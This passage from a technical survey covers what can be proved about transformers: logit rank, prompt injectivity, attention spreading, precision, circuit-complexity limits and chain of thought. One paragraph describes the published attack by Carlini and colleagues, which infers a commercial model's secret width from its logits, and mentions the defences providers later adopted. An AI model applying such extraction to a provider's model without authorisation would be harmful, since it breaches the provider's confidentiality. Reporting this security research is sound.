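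This approach gives up the standard attention mechanism. The attention weights no longer have to be positive or sum to one, so a head no longer takes an average of what it attends to. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes the same loss in a related design. The approach also excludes nearly all the models people use, because they have softmaxes and standard activation functions. Work of this kind is still rare. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, found only three substantive works on interpretability, fewer than for almost any other use of tensors in language models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial networks can compete with standard ones, but the only language model in their experiments had two layers.

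## Properties that can be proved of real models from their form

The exact formulas for whole networks either hold for one text at a time or require a new kind of network. Some weaker statements hold for ordinary deployed models on every text, because they follow from the form of the network, whatever its trained weights are.

### The rank of the logits

The logits for a prompt are $W_U r$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $r$ is the final vector, with $d$ entries. Suppose someone runs the model on $n$ prompts and sets the final vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$, and the logits as the columns of a matrix $Z$. Then

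$$Z = W_U R$$

Since $W_U$ has $d$ columns, the rank of $Z$ is at most $d$. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the logit vectors for all prompts lie in the same 4,096-dimensional subspace.

For example, suppose a network has width 1 and the rows of $W_U$ for "cat", "dog" and "fish" are 3, 2 and 1. The logits are then $3r$, $2r$ and $r$, so "cat" is the most likely of the three when $r$ is positive, and "fish" is when $r$ is negative. No prompt can make "dog" the most likely. A greater width removes this restriction but leaves others of the same kind.

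*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) first stated the limit for recurrent networks, the standard language models at the time. The argument uses only the output matrix and the softmax, so it carries over to transformers. Let $A$ be the table of the true log-probabilities of every token in every context. Adding a constant to all the logits of one context leaves its softmax unchanged, and adding such constants changes the rank of the table by at most 1. So if $d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$, every network of width $d$ gives wrong probabilities in at least one context.

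Nobody can compute the rank of $A$ for English. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high, because the next token depends on the context in many subtle ways. For example, "north" is often followed by "korea" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also averaged the outputs of several softmaxes, which lifts the restriction on rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard test set, this lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights. The result supports the hypothesis for the networks of 2017, whose widths were a few hundred, but it is little evidence of how much the restriction harms predictions at today's widths of several thousand. The theorem also excludes only an exact match, so a table of low rank might still come very close to $A$.

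The same algebra can reveal the width of commercial models whose designs are secret. If $W_U$ and $R$ both have rank $d$, then $Z$ has rank exactly $d$, so the width can be found from the logits alone. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to infer that OpenAI's models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI confirmed both widths. It also confirmed their result for gpt-3.5-turbo, but asked them not to publish it.

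The logits do not determine the output matrix completely. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

$$W_U R = (W_U G)(G^{-1} R)$$

so one can recover $W_U$ only up to an unknown $G$. Carlini and colleagues did recover it to that extent, and saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, which are nonlinear.

The architecture guarantees only that the rank is at most the width. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the method gave 757. When the researchers ran the model at higher precision, they found that it uses all 768 directions, but about a dozen so weakly that rounding had hidden them. A provider can also deliberately interfere with the measurement. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the disclosure, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) studies a defence that perturbs the logits to prevent accurate estimates of their rank.

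### Low rank across whole continuations

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, examined a larger matrix. Each row stands for a "history" $h$, such as a prompt, and each column for a "future" $f$ and a token $z$. The entry is the logit of $z$ after the model reads $h$ and then $f$, minus the average logit over all tokens.

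The columns for a single future form a block of rank at most $d$, but $k$ such blocks side by side can have rank $kd$ if there are enough rows. The architecture therefore gives no useful bound once there are many futures, so Golowich and colleagues had to measure the rank.

They used up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, and kept 50 likely tokens for each future. They computed the singular values, which give the size of the matrix along each of its independent directions. The $i$-th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha \approx 0.536$ for the open model OLMo-7b. When $\alpha$ is above ½, the squares $i^{-2\alpha}$ have a finite sum, so some fixed rank captures any given share of the matrix, however large the matrix grows. When $\alpha$ is below ½, the rank needed for a close approximation grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

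A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training. The low rank appeared early in training, so it is a property of trained models and does not follow from the architecture alone, as the bound of $d$ on the rank of the next-token logits does.

However, an exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, so "low rank" is a modest claim when measured by the sum of squares. If the power law continued forever, a rank of about 8,600 would capture half of that sum, but capturing 90% would take a rank of about $4 \times 10^{13}$.

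Golowich and colleagues' experiment with text generation is more persuasive. They approximated the row of a target prompt by a weighted sum of the rows of other prompts, then generated a continuation by applying the same weights to those prompts' logits at each step. Over 15 tokens, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those from an earlier training checkpoint or from the same model with a shortened context. This remained true, with larger errors, when the other prompts were nonsense made by shuffling tokens. However, they still had to run the model on the target prompt to find the weights.

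They also proved that a model has exactly low rank in this sense if and only if it is equivalent to a simple recurrent model. That model keeps a vector $x_t$ of length $d$, draws the next token from $\mathrm{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1})$, and then multiplies the vector by a matrix that depends on the token drawn:

$$x_t = A_{z_t,t}\, x_{t-1}$$

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives further learning guarantees based on the same property. Trained transformers have this property only approximately, so such theorems describe idealised versions of them.

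### Whether different prompts give different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all weights, no two different prompts end in the same final vector. This is surprising because several parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation maps $x$ and $2x$ to almost the same vector, and ReLU maps both −1 and −2 to 0.

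The theorem is compatible with lossy components because only finitely many token sequences fit in a finite window. Similarly, projecting three-dimensional space onto a line merges infinitely many points, but a finite set of distinct points stays distinct for almost every direction of the line. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise states that a transformer is invertible on the inputs that real tokens produce, though not on arbitrary inputs.

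The proof uses the squared distance $D(\theta)$ between the final vectors of two fixed prompts $s$ and $s'$ when the weights are $\theta$.

1. $D$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Exponentials, products, square roots of positive numbers and smooth activation functions all have this property, and combining them preserves it.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. (Polynomials in one variable are the familiar case, since a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots.)
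3. $D$ is not zero everywhere, because one can build weights by hand that separate the two prompts. For instance, a head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy its token to the last position.
4. Random initial weights therefore land on a zero of $D$ with probability zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them at once.

Training a transformer by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 has zero probability of moving the weights onto the bad set, where collisions occur, in any finite number of steps. This is because, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, such a step can't flatten a region of weights with positive volume into a set of volume zero, though it can stretch or bend the region. A step size of 1 can flatten a region in a simple case. With a single weight and the loss $\theta^2/2$, a step multiplies $\theta$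 by $1-\eta$, so $\eta = 1$ would send every starting point to 0.

The proof needs smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover the ReLU in microgpt, which is zero for negative inputs but not for positive ones. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, on batches or on all the data, but not refinements such as Adam. It also assumes exact real numbers, and its guarantee doesn't extend to quantised models, whose weights are stored in only a few bits each.

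Nikolaou and colleagues searched trained models for collisions, which they defined as two different prompts whose final vectors are less than $10^{-6}$ apart. They compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, which by their count gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in either test, or in models quantised to 4 or 8 bits.

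These tests cover a tiny and fairly easy part of the possible prompts. Two random documents differ in many places. In the second test, the prompts differ in their last token, whose embedding directly enters the residual stream at the position the researchers measured. A harder case is a pair of long prompts that end alike and differ by a single token in a repetitive passage.

The researchers also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly. They point out that anyone who stores such vectors is in effect storing the user's text. Recovering a prompt from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but they left finding an efficient method to future work.

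### How attention spreads over long contexts

If a vector contains the whole prompt, the model may still be unable to pick out the part it needs. Attention does the picking, and the softmax limits how well it can do so in a long text. Suppose all the scores lie between $m$ and $M$. The numerator of any attention weight is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator is a sum of $n$ terms that are each at least $e^m$, so

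$$\alpha_k \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

If scores stay within a fixed range, no token's weight can hold steady as the context grows. If one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, its weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$, which is 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and about 0.015 among 10,000. The lead needed to maintain a given weight grows with the logarithm of the length, so a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 tokens requires a lead of 9.6. The induction head that put 99% of its weight on the right token in "A B C A" would put only about 23% on it in a text of 10,000 tokens.

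Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a trained transformer cannot keep its attention concentrated by letting its scores grow with the length of the text. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many input vectors. An attention head outputs an average of values, which stays within their range, and an MLP is continuous, so it maps a bounded range to a bounded range. The scores in every layer therefore stay within limits that do not depend on the length of the text. With bounded scores, every head that attends to the whole text must spread its attention out once the text is long enough.

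How soon this happens depends on the range of scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two open models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B the range averaged 5.69 across heads, and the largest was 14.78. In Gemma 7B the average was 5.82 and the largest was 32.74. For a head with the average range in Gemma 2B, the bound means that no token in this file can get more than about 7% of the attention. For the head with the largest range in that model, the bound does not limit attention until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens, and for the corresponding head in Gemma 7B it does not do so at any practical length. The theorem therefore applies to every such head in the limit, but it constrains only some of them within a real context window.

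They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of at most 16. The network was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, but its accuracy fell to 81.3% with 256 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, while its attention became visibly more even. Attention also spread out in Gemma 2B when the researchers asked it for the maximum of longer lists of numbers.

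The spreading of attention was probably not the only cause of the errors. Veličković and colleagues warn that putting all the weight on the top-scoring item lowers accuracy, because on large sets the wrong item sometimes gets the top score. Their milder correction, which sharpens the softmax when attention is too even, raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384.

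The theorem does not apply to some attention designs. A head that sees only a fixed number of recent tokens never divides its attention among more than that number. The theorem also does not apply if attention weights don't have to sum to one, though this makes it harder to rank tokens against each other.

### Long prompts at finite precision

When attention spreads over more tokens, one extra token makes less difference. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a prompt with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the final vectors at the two last positions become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, provided that the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance. Both last positions start from the same embedding, and attention at both averages over almost the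 same tokens. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the extra token has a weight of order $1/n$, so the two vectors are nearly equal after the first layer. The same argument applies to each later layer.

This seems to contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, but both can be true. Take a head that attends equally to every token, and a text that consists of one 0 followed by $n$ ones. If each token's value is the digit itself, the head outputs $n/(n+1)$. With one more 1 it outputs $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and the difference is

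$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

This difference is never zero, so in exact arithmetic the two texts always give different outputs. But it falls below any positive threshold as $n$ grows. At $n = 100$ the outputs are 0.99010 and 0.99020, which both round to 0.98828 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format.

Rounding in fact guarantees collisions. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are about $2^{66{,}439}$ different prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a final vector, whatever the weights are. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, which is one reason why a search through ordinary documents would not find such a pair. (The precision that one assumes also matters for theorems about what a transformer can compute.)

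Barbero and colleagues showed that the vectors can come very close on much shorter prompts. They asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a sequence of ones, and compared its final vectors with those for a sequence one digit longer. At a length of about 50, the difference was already near the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly when random digits replaced the ones. In a similar test, the model had to copy a long string of ones, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

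The model's answers get worse well before two prompts' final vectors become exactly equal. The logits are a linear function of the final vector, so nearly equal vectors give nearly the same next-token probabilities, even though someone with the exact vectors might still be able to tell which prompt produced each.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. They asked it for the last digit of sequences of ones that ended in a zero. When the sequences reached about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit.

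To explain the difference, they counted the routes by which a token's information can reach the last position if it either stays put or moves to a later position at each layer. Over three layers, a token five positions before the last has 21 routes, while the last token has only one. They used these routes to derive an upper bound on how much the final vector depends on each token, treating the attention weights as fixed. An upper bound can show that a token has little influence, but not that it has a lot, so this explanation is plausible but not proved.

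The test with Gemini is also less direct evidence for the collapse theorem than the measurements on Gemma. The theorem concerns a repeated last token, while here the last digit is the only one that differs, and outsiders can't inspect Gemini's vectors. Gemini did significantly better when the prompt included a hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1, so it could still detect the zero at those lengths.

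## What a transformer can and cannot compute

Rounding and the spreading of attention make long prompts hard for a trained model, but they don't show which tasks a transformer could do with better weights. For inputs of a fixed length, a large enough transformer can represent nearly every function, but a transformer of fixed size probably can't do some ordinary tasks on inputs that can be arbitrarily long.

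### Universal approximation

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers can approximate any continuous function from $n$ vectors to $n$ vectors on a bounded region, with an average error below any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Two attention heads of size 1 and an MLP with four neurons in each layer are enough, whatever the number of vectors and their dimension.

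The network in the proof is a lookup table. Yun and colleagues divide the region of inputs into small cubes of side $\delta$ and treat the function as constant on each cube. A stack of attention layers then gives each token a number that depends on the token and its whole context, so "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". MLPs convert each number into the required output. The attention stack has $\delta^{-d} + 1$ layers, which is about 10 billion for vectors of 10 entries and $\delta = 0.1$, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors over a thousand times as long.

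Even a more efficient construction would explain little. The theorem applies equally to the tasks that language models do well and to those they fail at, so it can't explain the difference. Mathematicians had also proved by 1991 that an ordinary network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so the property doesn't distinguish transformers from older networks. The network in the theorem works for only one input length $n$, and a longer input may need a different network.

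### Circuits of fixed depth

To find tasks that a transformer can't do, theorists fix the number of layers and consider inputs of every length. They compare the transformer with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of gates that each compute one bit from their input bits. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a task needs a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$.

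The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With some inputs set to constants, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1.

TC0 circuits can do more than their fixed depth suggests. For example, they can decide whether the number of 1s among $n$ bits is odd. One row of gates tests whether there are at least $k$ 1s, for each $k$ from 1 to $n$. There are exactly $k$ 1s if the test for $k$ succeeds and the test for $k+1$ fails, so an OR gate over all odd $k$ gives the answer. The circuit needs only a few gates per input bit, and its depth is four for every $n$.

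Theorists usually also require a simple program that can write out the circuit for any given $n$. Without this condition, called uniformity, a family could have the right answer built in for each length, even for problems that no algorithm solves. As Kolaitis and Sengupta set out, the classes are nested:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{LOGSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{PTIME}$$

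LOGSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$ on an input of length $n$, and PTIME contains those it can solve in polynomial time. The classes form a chain, $\text{AC0} \subseteq \text{TC0} \subseteq \text{LOGSPACE} \subseteq \text{PTIME}$. The first inclusion is strict because majority is in TC0 but provably outside AC0. No other inclusion in the chain is known to be strict, and nobody has proved that TC0 and PTIME are different.

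### Simulating a transformer layer by layer

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if each of its vectors has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. A vector of that size can hold a token's position and point to a few other tokens, but it can't store the whole input.

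The proof uses the function's table, which is small because $c \log_2 n$ bits have only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values. A circuit can compute the function with one AND gate for each row of the table and one OR gate for each bit of the output. Its depth is 3, counting the NOT gates. For $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 1$, the table has 1,024 rows.

The circuit for the transformer then goes as follows.

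1. The starting vector at each position depends only on the token and the position, so a table of depth 3 gives it.
2. The unnormalised attention weight between two positions depends on two vectors, or $2c \log_2 n$ bits. Tables of depth 3 compute it for all pairs at once.
3. The softmax denominator is a sum of $n$ numbers. Threshold gates can add them, to the precision required, in some fixed depth $d_\oplus$.
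4. Tables of depth 3 multiply each vector by its weight, and another sum of depth $d_\oplus$ adds up the results.
5. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so one more table of depth 3 covers the MLP, the normalisation and the addition to the residual stream.

A layer has depth $9 + 2d_\oplus$, and a network of $L$ layers has depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,L$$

The formula doesn't contain $n$. The argument also makes no use of the weights or of the exact form of the softmax.

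A circuit of polynomial size can still be enormous. For a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, the table would have $2^{65{,}536}$ rows. Smaller circuits exist for matrix products, but the theorem concerns only how the size grows with $n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal argue that transformers have this limit because they process all positions in parallel, which also makes them fast to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

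The class changes with the type of attention and the precision. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which considers only the positions with the highest score. Unique hard attention copies from one of them, and average hard attention takes the mean of all that tie. The main results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for networks that write no intermediate tokens, are these:

| Attention | Precision | Every solvable problem is in |
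|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any rational numbers | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | A fixed number of bits | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Proportional to $\log n$ bits | TC0 |

Precision matters because a head that averages over all $n$ tokens gives each one a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero for large enough $n$ if the number of bits is fixed. The head can then no longer count. For softmax and average hard attention, the bounds are essentially tight if the width can grow polynomially with $n$. Transformers with unique hard attention cannot solve some AC0 problems.

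Real models have fixed precision, so strictly they belong in the AC0 row. But logarithmic precision is probably the better idealisation at the input lengths people use. For an input of a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 20, which is close to the 16 or 32 bits that models use to store a number.

### Composing permutations

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone rearranges them $n$ times. Each rearrangement is one token, and the task is to give the final order. A person would keep the current order in mind and update it $n$ times.

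Combining the rearrangements in parallel is quicker. Composition is associative, so neighbouring rearrangements can be combined in pairs, and the results paired again. This reduces 1,024 rearrangements to 512, then 256, and to one after 10 rounds. In general it takes $\log_2 n$ rounds. If each round needs at least one layer, any fixed number of layers is too few once $n$ is large enough.

This doesn't prove the task impossible at fixed depth, since there might be a shortcut. There is one for two cups, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and a circuit of depth four can determine that. With three cups, the order of the moves matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. More elaborate counting still works in fixed depth for up to four cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that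 a TC0 circuit for five cups would yield TC0 circuits for every problem in the class NC1, which includes the evaluation of arbitrary Boolean formulas. Most complexity theorists think no such circuits exist.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned the tree into a transformer. They proved that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough for this task, and for recognising any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass. For 1,024 permutations this comes to 45 layers. Read the other way, the formula guarantees 64 permutations with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. (The introduction to their paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.)

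They also tested the prediction on trained networks. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, using the 60 even permutations of five objects, and recorded the last position at which a network was still right at least 95% of the time. The number of layers $\ell$ needed to reach position $n$ was close to

$$\ell = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

with an $r^2$ of 0.93. By this fit, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less. With 6 layers, each doubling of the width added only about 7 permutations, so reaching 100 would take a width of roughly 840,000 if the trend continued. This agrees with another of their theorems, that a network of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with $n$.

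The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the construction, but the trained networks needed fewer layers overall. By the fit, 256 permutations take about 23 layers, while the construction uses 37. So the experiment supports the logarithmic growth but also shows that the construction uses more layers than necessary at these lengths. The exact slope is uncertain because the fit uses seven depths and the best of several training runs at each.

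### Blank tokens and repeated layers

A transformer can also do more computation without new weights, and one way is to append blank tokens, called padding, which are the same for every input. Attention compares about $n^2$ pairs among $n$ tokens, and some tasks in TC0 seem to need more comparisons than that. For example, the obvious method to check whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero tests about $n^3$ triples. With $n^3$ blank tokens, each can test one triple.

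Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) generalised this idea in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. With $n^k$ blank tokens, a network has one token for every way of choosing $k$ positions in the text, so it can evaluate any formula with $k$ variables in a logic known to describe TC0. A transformer with average hard attention, a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in TC0.

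To get beyond $\mathrm{TC}^0$, a padded transformer can repeat a block of layers more often on longer inputs. If the number of repetitions grows as $(\log n)^m$ with input length $n$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in $\mathrm{TC}^m$, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate.

The repetition helps, for example, in finding out whether a network of roads connects two towns. Suppose the transformer has already computed which pairs of towns have a route of at most 4 roads between them. Two towns have a route of at most 8 roads if some third town is within 4 roads of both. Each repetition doubles the route length the transformer can check, so 7 repetitions are enough for 128 towns. The full construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* takes $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers for $n$ towns, or 32 layers for 128 towns.

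The construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens for $n$ towns, which is about 2 million for 128 towns. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion towns and call this limit practically unbounded. But that many towns would require about $10^{28}$ blank tokens, so the number of tokens would limit the construction before the number of layers did.

Theorems about what a transformer can compute often change when a detail of the model changes. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that padding removes much of this sensitivity. With polynomially many blank tokens, softmax and average hard attention can solve the same class of problems. Fixed and growing widths also give the same class, provided that each position can hold at least about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length. Precision and depth still matter. At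 fixed depth, fixed precision gives exactly AC0, and logarithmic or greater precision gives exactly TC0.

Svete and colleagues argue that robust results are more likely to describe real models. That seems right for the choice of attention. But real models rarely run with $n^3$ blank tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal report mixed results from attempts to make padding useful in practice.

### Chain of thought

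Because blank tokens are known in advance, the network can process them all at once. In a chain of thought, each new token depends on the ones before it, so every token adds another pass through all the layers. This makes tracking the cups easy, because the model can write down the current order after each rearrangement, and each new token requires only one lookup in a 120 × 120 table.

How much this adds depends on the length of the chain. The following results, from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, assume logarithmic precision except where the table states otherwise:

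| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute | Attention in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC0 | Softmax |
| About $n$ | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time | Average hard |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly PTIME | Average hard |
| No limit | Everything that any computer can compute | Average hard with arbitrary precision, or softmax |

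A chain of thought of logarithmic length doesn't help because there are too few possible chains. With two symbols and a length of $\log_2 n$, there are only $n$. A circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether the transformer would generate each token, and keep the chain that passes every test. With a larger fixed alphabet or a constant factor in the length, the number of chains is still polynomial in $n$.

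For polynomial chains, the proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each intermediate token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The tape is not stored, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the latest earlier step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. For example, suppose the machine writes X in cell 1, moves right to cell 2 and then moves back left. The latest earlier step in cell 1 wrote X, so the head now reads X.

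This lookup requires attention to select exactly one earlier step, which is easy with hard attention and difficult with softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lookup by simulating a counter machine, which can compute anything a Turing machine can. A counter machine has no tape, only a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. A softmax head can compare counts because attending equally to all tokens gives the fraction of tokens of each kind.

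Their result requires multiplying the softmax scores by $\log n$, which counteracts the spreading of attention over long texts. Counting alone ignores the order of the letters, so without information about relative positions their construction works for strings such as "aaaa" but can't recognise palindromes. With that information, it works for all inputs.

The simulation is also very slow. A counter machine has to store the contents of a tape as a number and count through it in small steps. With 20 binary cells, that number can be as large as about a million. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which compares proofs of Turing completeness, lists exponential overhead for this proof.

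Turing completeness is a poor guide to what a language model can do in practice, because it requires chains of unlimited length, which a model with a fixed window can't write. It also differs from universal approximation, which concerns continuous functions on inputs of a fixed length. Yun and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other.

### A lower bound without conjectures

The claim that composing permutations is too hard for a fixed-depth transformer relies on an unproved assumption about TC0. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives the first impossibility proof for multi-layer decoders that needs no such assumption.

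Their task is a chain of lookups. Suppose a prompt lists the city of every office, then the office of every employee, and finally one employee's name, and asks for the city. A decoder can't look ahead, so while it processes the list of cities it doesn't know which office will matter. The general task has $L$ tables, and the table that is needed last comes first. (In the exact version, most lookups also take an extra argument from the end of the prompt.)

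Chen and colleagues proved that no decoder with $L$ layers can do this for all inputs if

$$H d_h p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d_h$ the size of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number. One more layer makes the task easy, since a decoder with $L+1$ layers needs only a size that grows as a power of $\log n$. A decoder with a single layer can also do it if it may write down $L$ intermediate results.

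The proof models the network as a group of participants exchanging messages. Each participant holds one part of the prompt, each layer is one round of messages, and the product $H d_h p$ limits how many bits a message can carry. If the messages are short enough, then after every round, many versions of the early tables would have produced exactly the same messages. Some of these versions have different answers, so the network must get at least one of them wrong. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had used a similar argument, with three people exchanging messages, for a single layer and two functions.

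The bound is unconditional, but it applies only to extremely long prompts. For one layer and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 2.4, and $H d_h p$ exceeds that even for microgpt's single layer. A layer of width 4,096 with 16-bit numbers has $H d_h p = 65{,}536$, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it until the prompt reached about $10^{77}$ tokens. With more layers, the prompt would have to be even longer. The difficulty may well begin at much shorter lengths, but this proof doesn't show that.

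The method also depends on the mask. In an encoder, where every position can attend to every other, about $\log L$ layers are enough for the same task. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable impossibility proof for encoders would settle long-open questions about circuits.

### What "cannot" means for current models

The statement that transformers cannot compose permutations leaves out several premises of the theorem behind it.

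One assumption behind the limits on what a transformer can compute is that the input may be arbitrarily long. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, are enough to compose about 4 million permutations, far more than fit in a window of 256,000 tokens. So the theory does not exclude a model of that depth from solving every instance that fits in its window, even without a chain of thought. If the model fails on 1,000 permutations, it is because training did not produce a suitable algorithm or because some layers are used for other work.

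Most of the impossibility results are also conditional. According to *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, solving systems of linear equations is impossible if TC0 differs from PTIME, and deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is impossible if TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Almost all complexity theorists believe both inequalities, but nobody has proved either. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to probe such conjectures. If a trained network generalised perfectly to harder instances of a problem thought to lie outside TC0, that would hint that the problem lies inside it.

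A third premise is that the network must be right on every input. A model may do well on typical instances of a problem whose worst cases are out of reach. Permutations are an exception, because random instances are as hard as any. To disguise the product $a_1 a_2 a_3$, choose random permutations $r_1$ and $r_2$ and write it as

$$(a_1 r_1)\,(r_1^{-1} a_2 r_2)\,(r_2^{-1} a_3)$$

The three factors look random, but their product is unchanged. If a small circuit were right on 90% of random sequences, one could take any sequence, give the circuit several randomized versions with the same product, and probably find that product by majority vote. This makes the task a fairer test of the theory than most.

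For current reasoning models, the theorem's most important premise is that the network answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem does not cover a decoder that reads its own output. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the TC0 bound applies to the computation of each token but not to the whole computation that produces the final answer.

The theory still makes predictions about such models. If composing permutations is outside TC0, a model with a fixed number of layers must write more than about $\log n$ tokens to do it on long inputs, and blank tokens can't replace the written ones. The computation must therefore depend partly on what the chain contains, although people needn't be able to read it. If PTIME differs from NP, no model can solve every instance of satisfiability with chains of polynomial length, so on the worst cases it must either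 fail sometimes or write chains that soon become too long to be practical.

The evidence for these predictions comes mainly from small networks. The experiments on permutations tested the effects of depth and width, not chains of thought. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers with chains of thought on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, and report that the networks generalised to longer inputs, as their theory predicts. Chen and colleagues point to experiments from 2023 in which language models got rapidly worse at multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps increased. This supports the theory only weakly, because such models can fail on problems with many steps for many other reasons. For example, training may not have produced weights that work.

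## What training finds among the things a transformer can compute

The easiest way to study whether training finds weights that work is to use a task for which somebody has already built such weights by hand. The standard choice is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A threshold circuit of depth four can compute parity, so it lies well within the TC0 bound. The recurrent networks that came before transformers learn it easily and remain accurate on strings longer than those they were trained on. Transformers have trouble learning it at all, and those that learn it on short strings fail on longer ones.

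### Parity and average sensitivity

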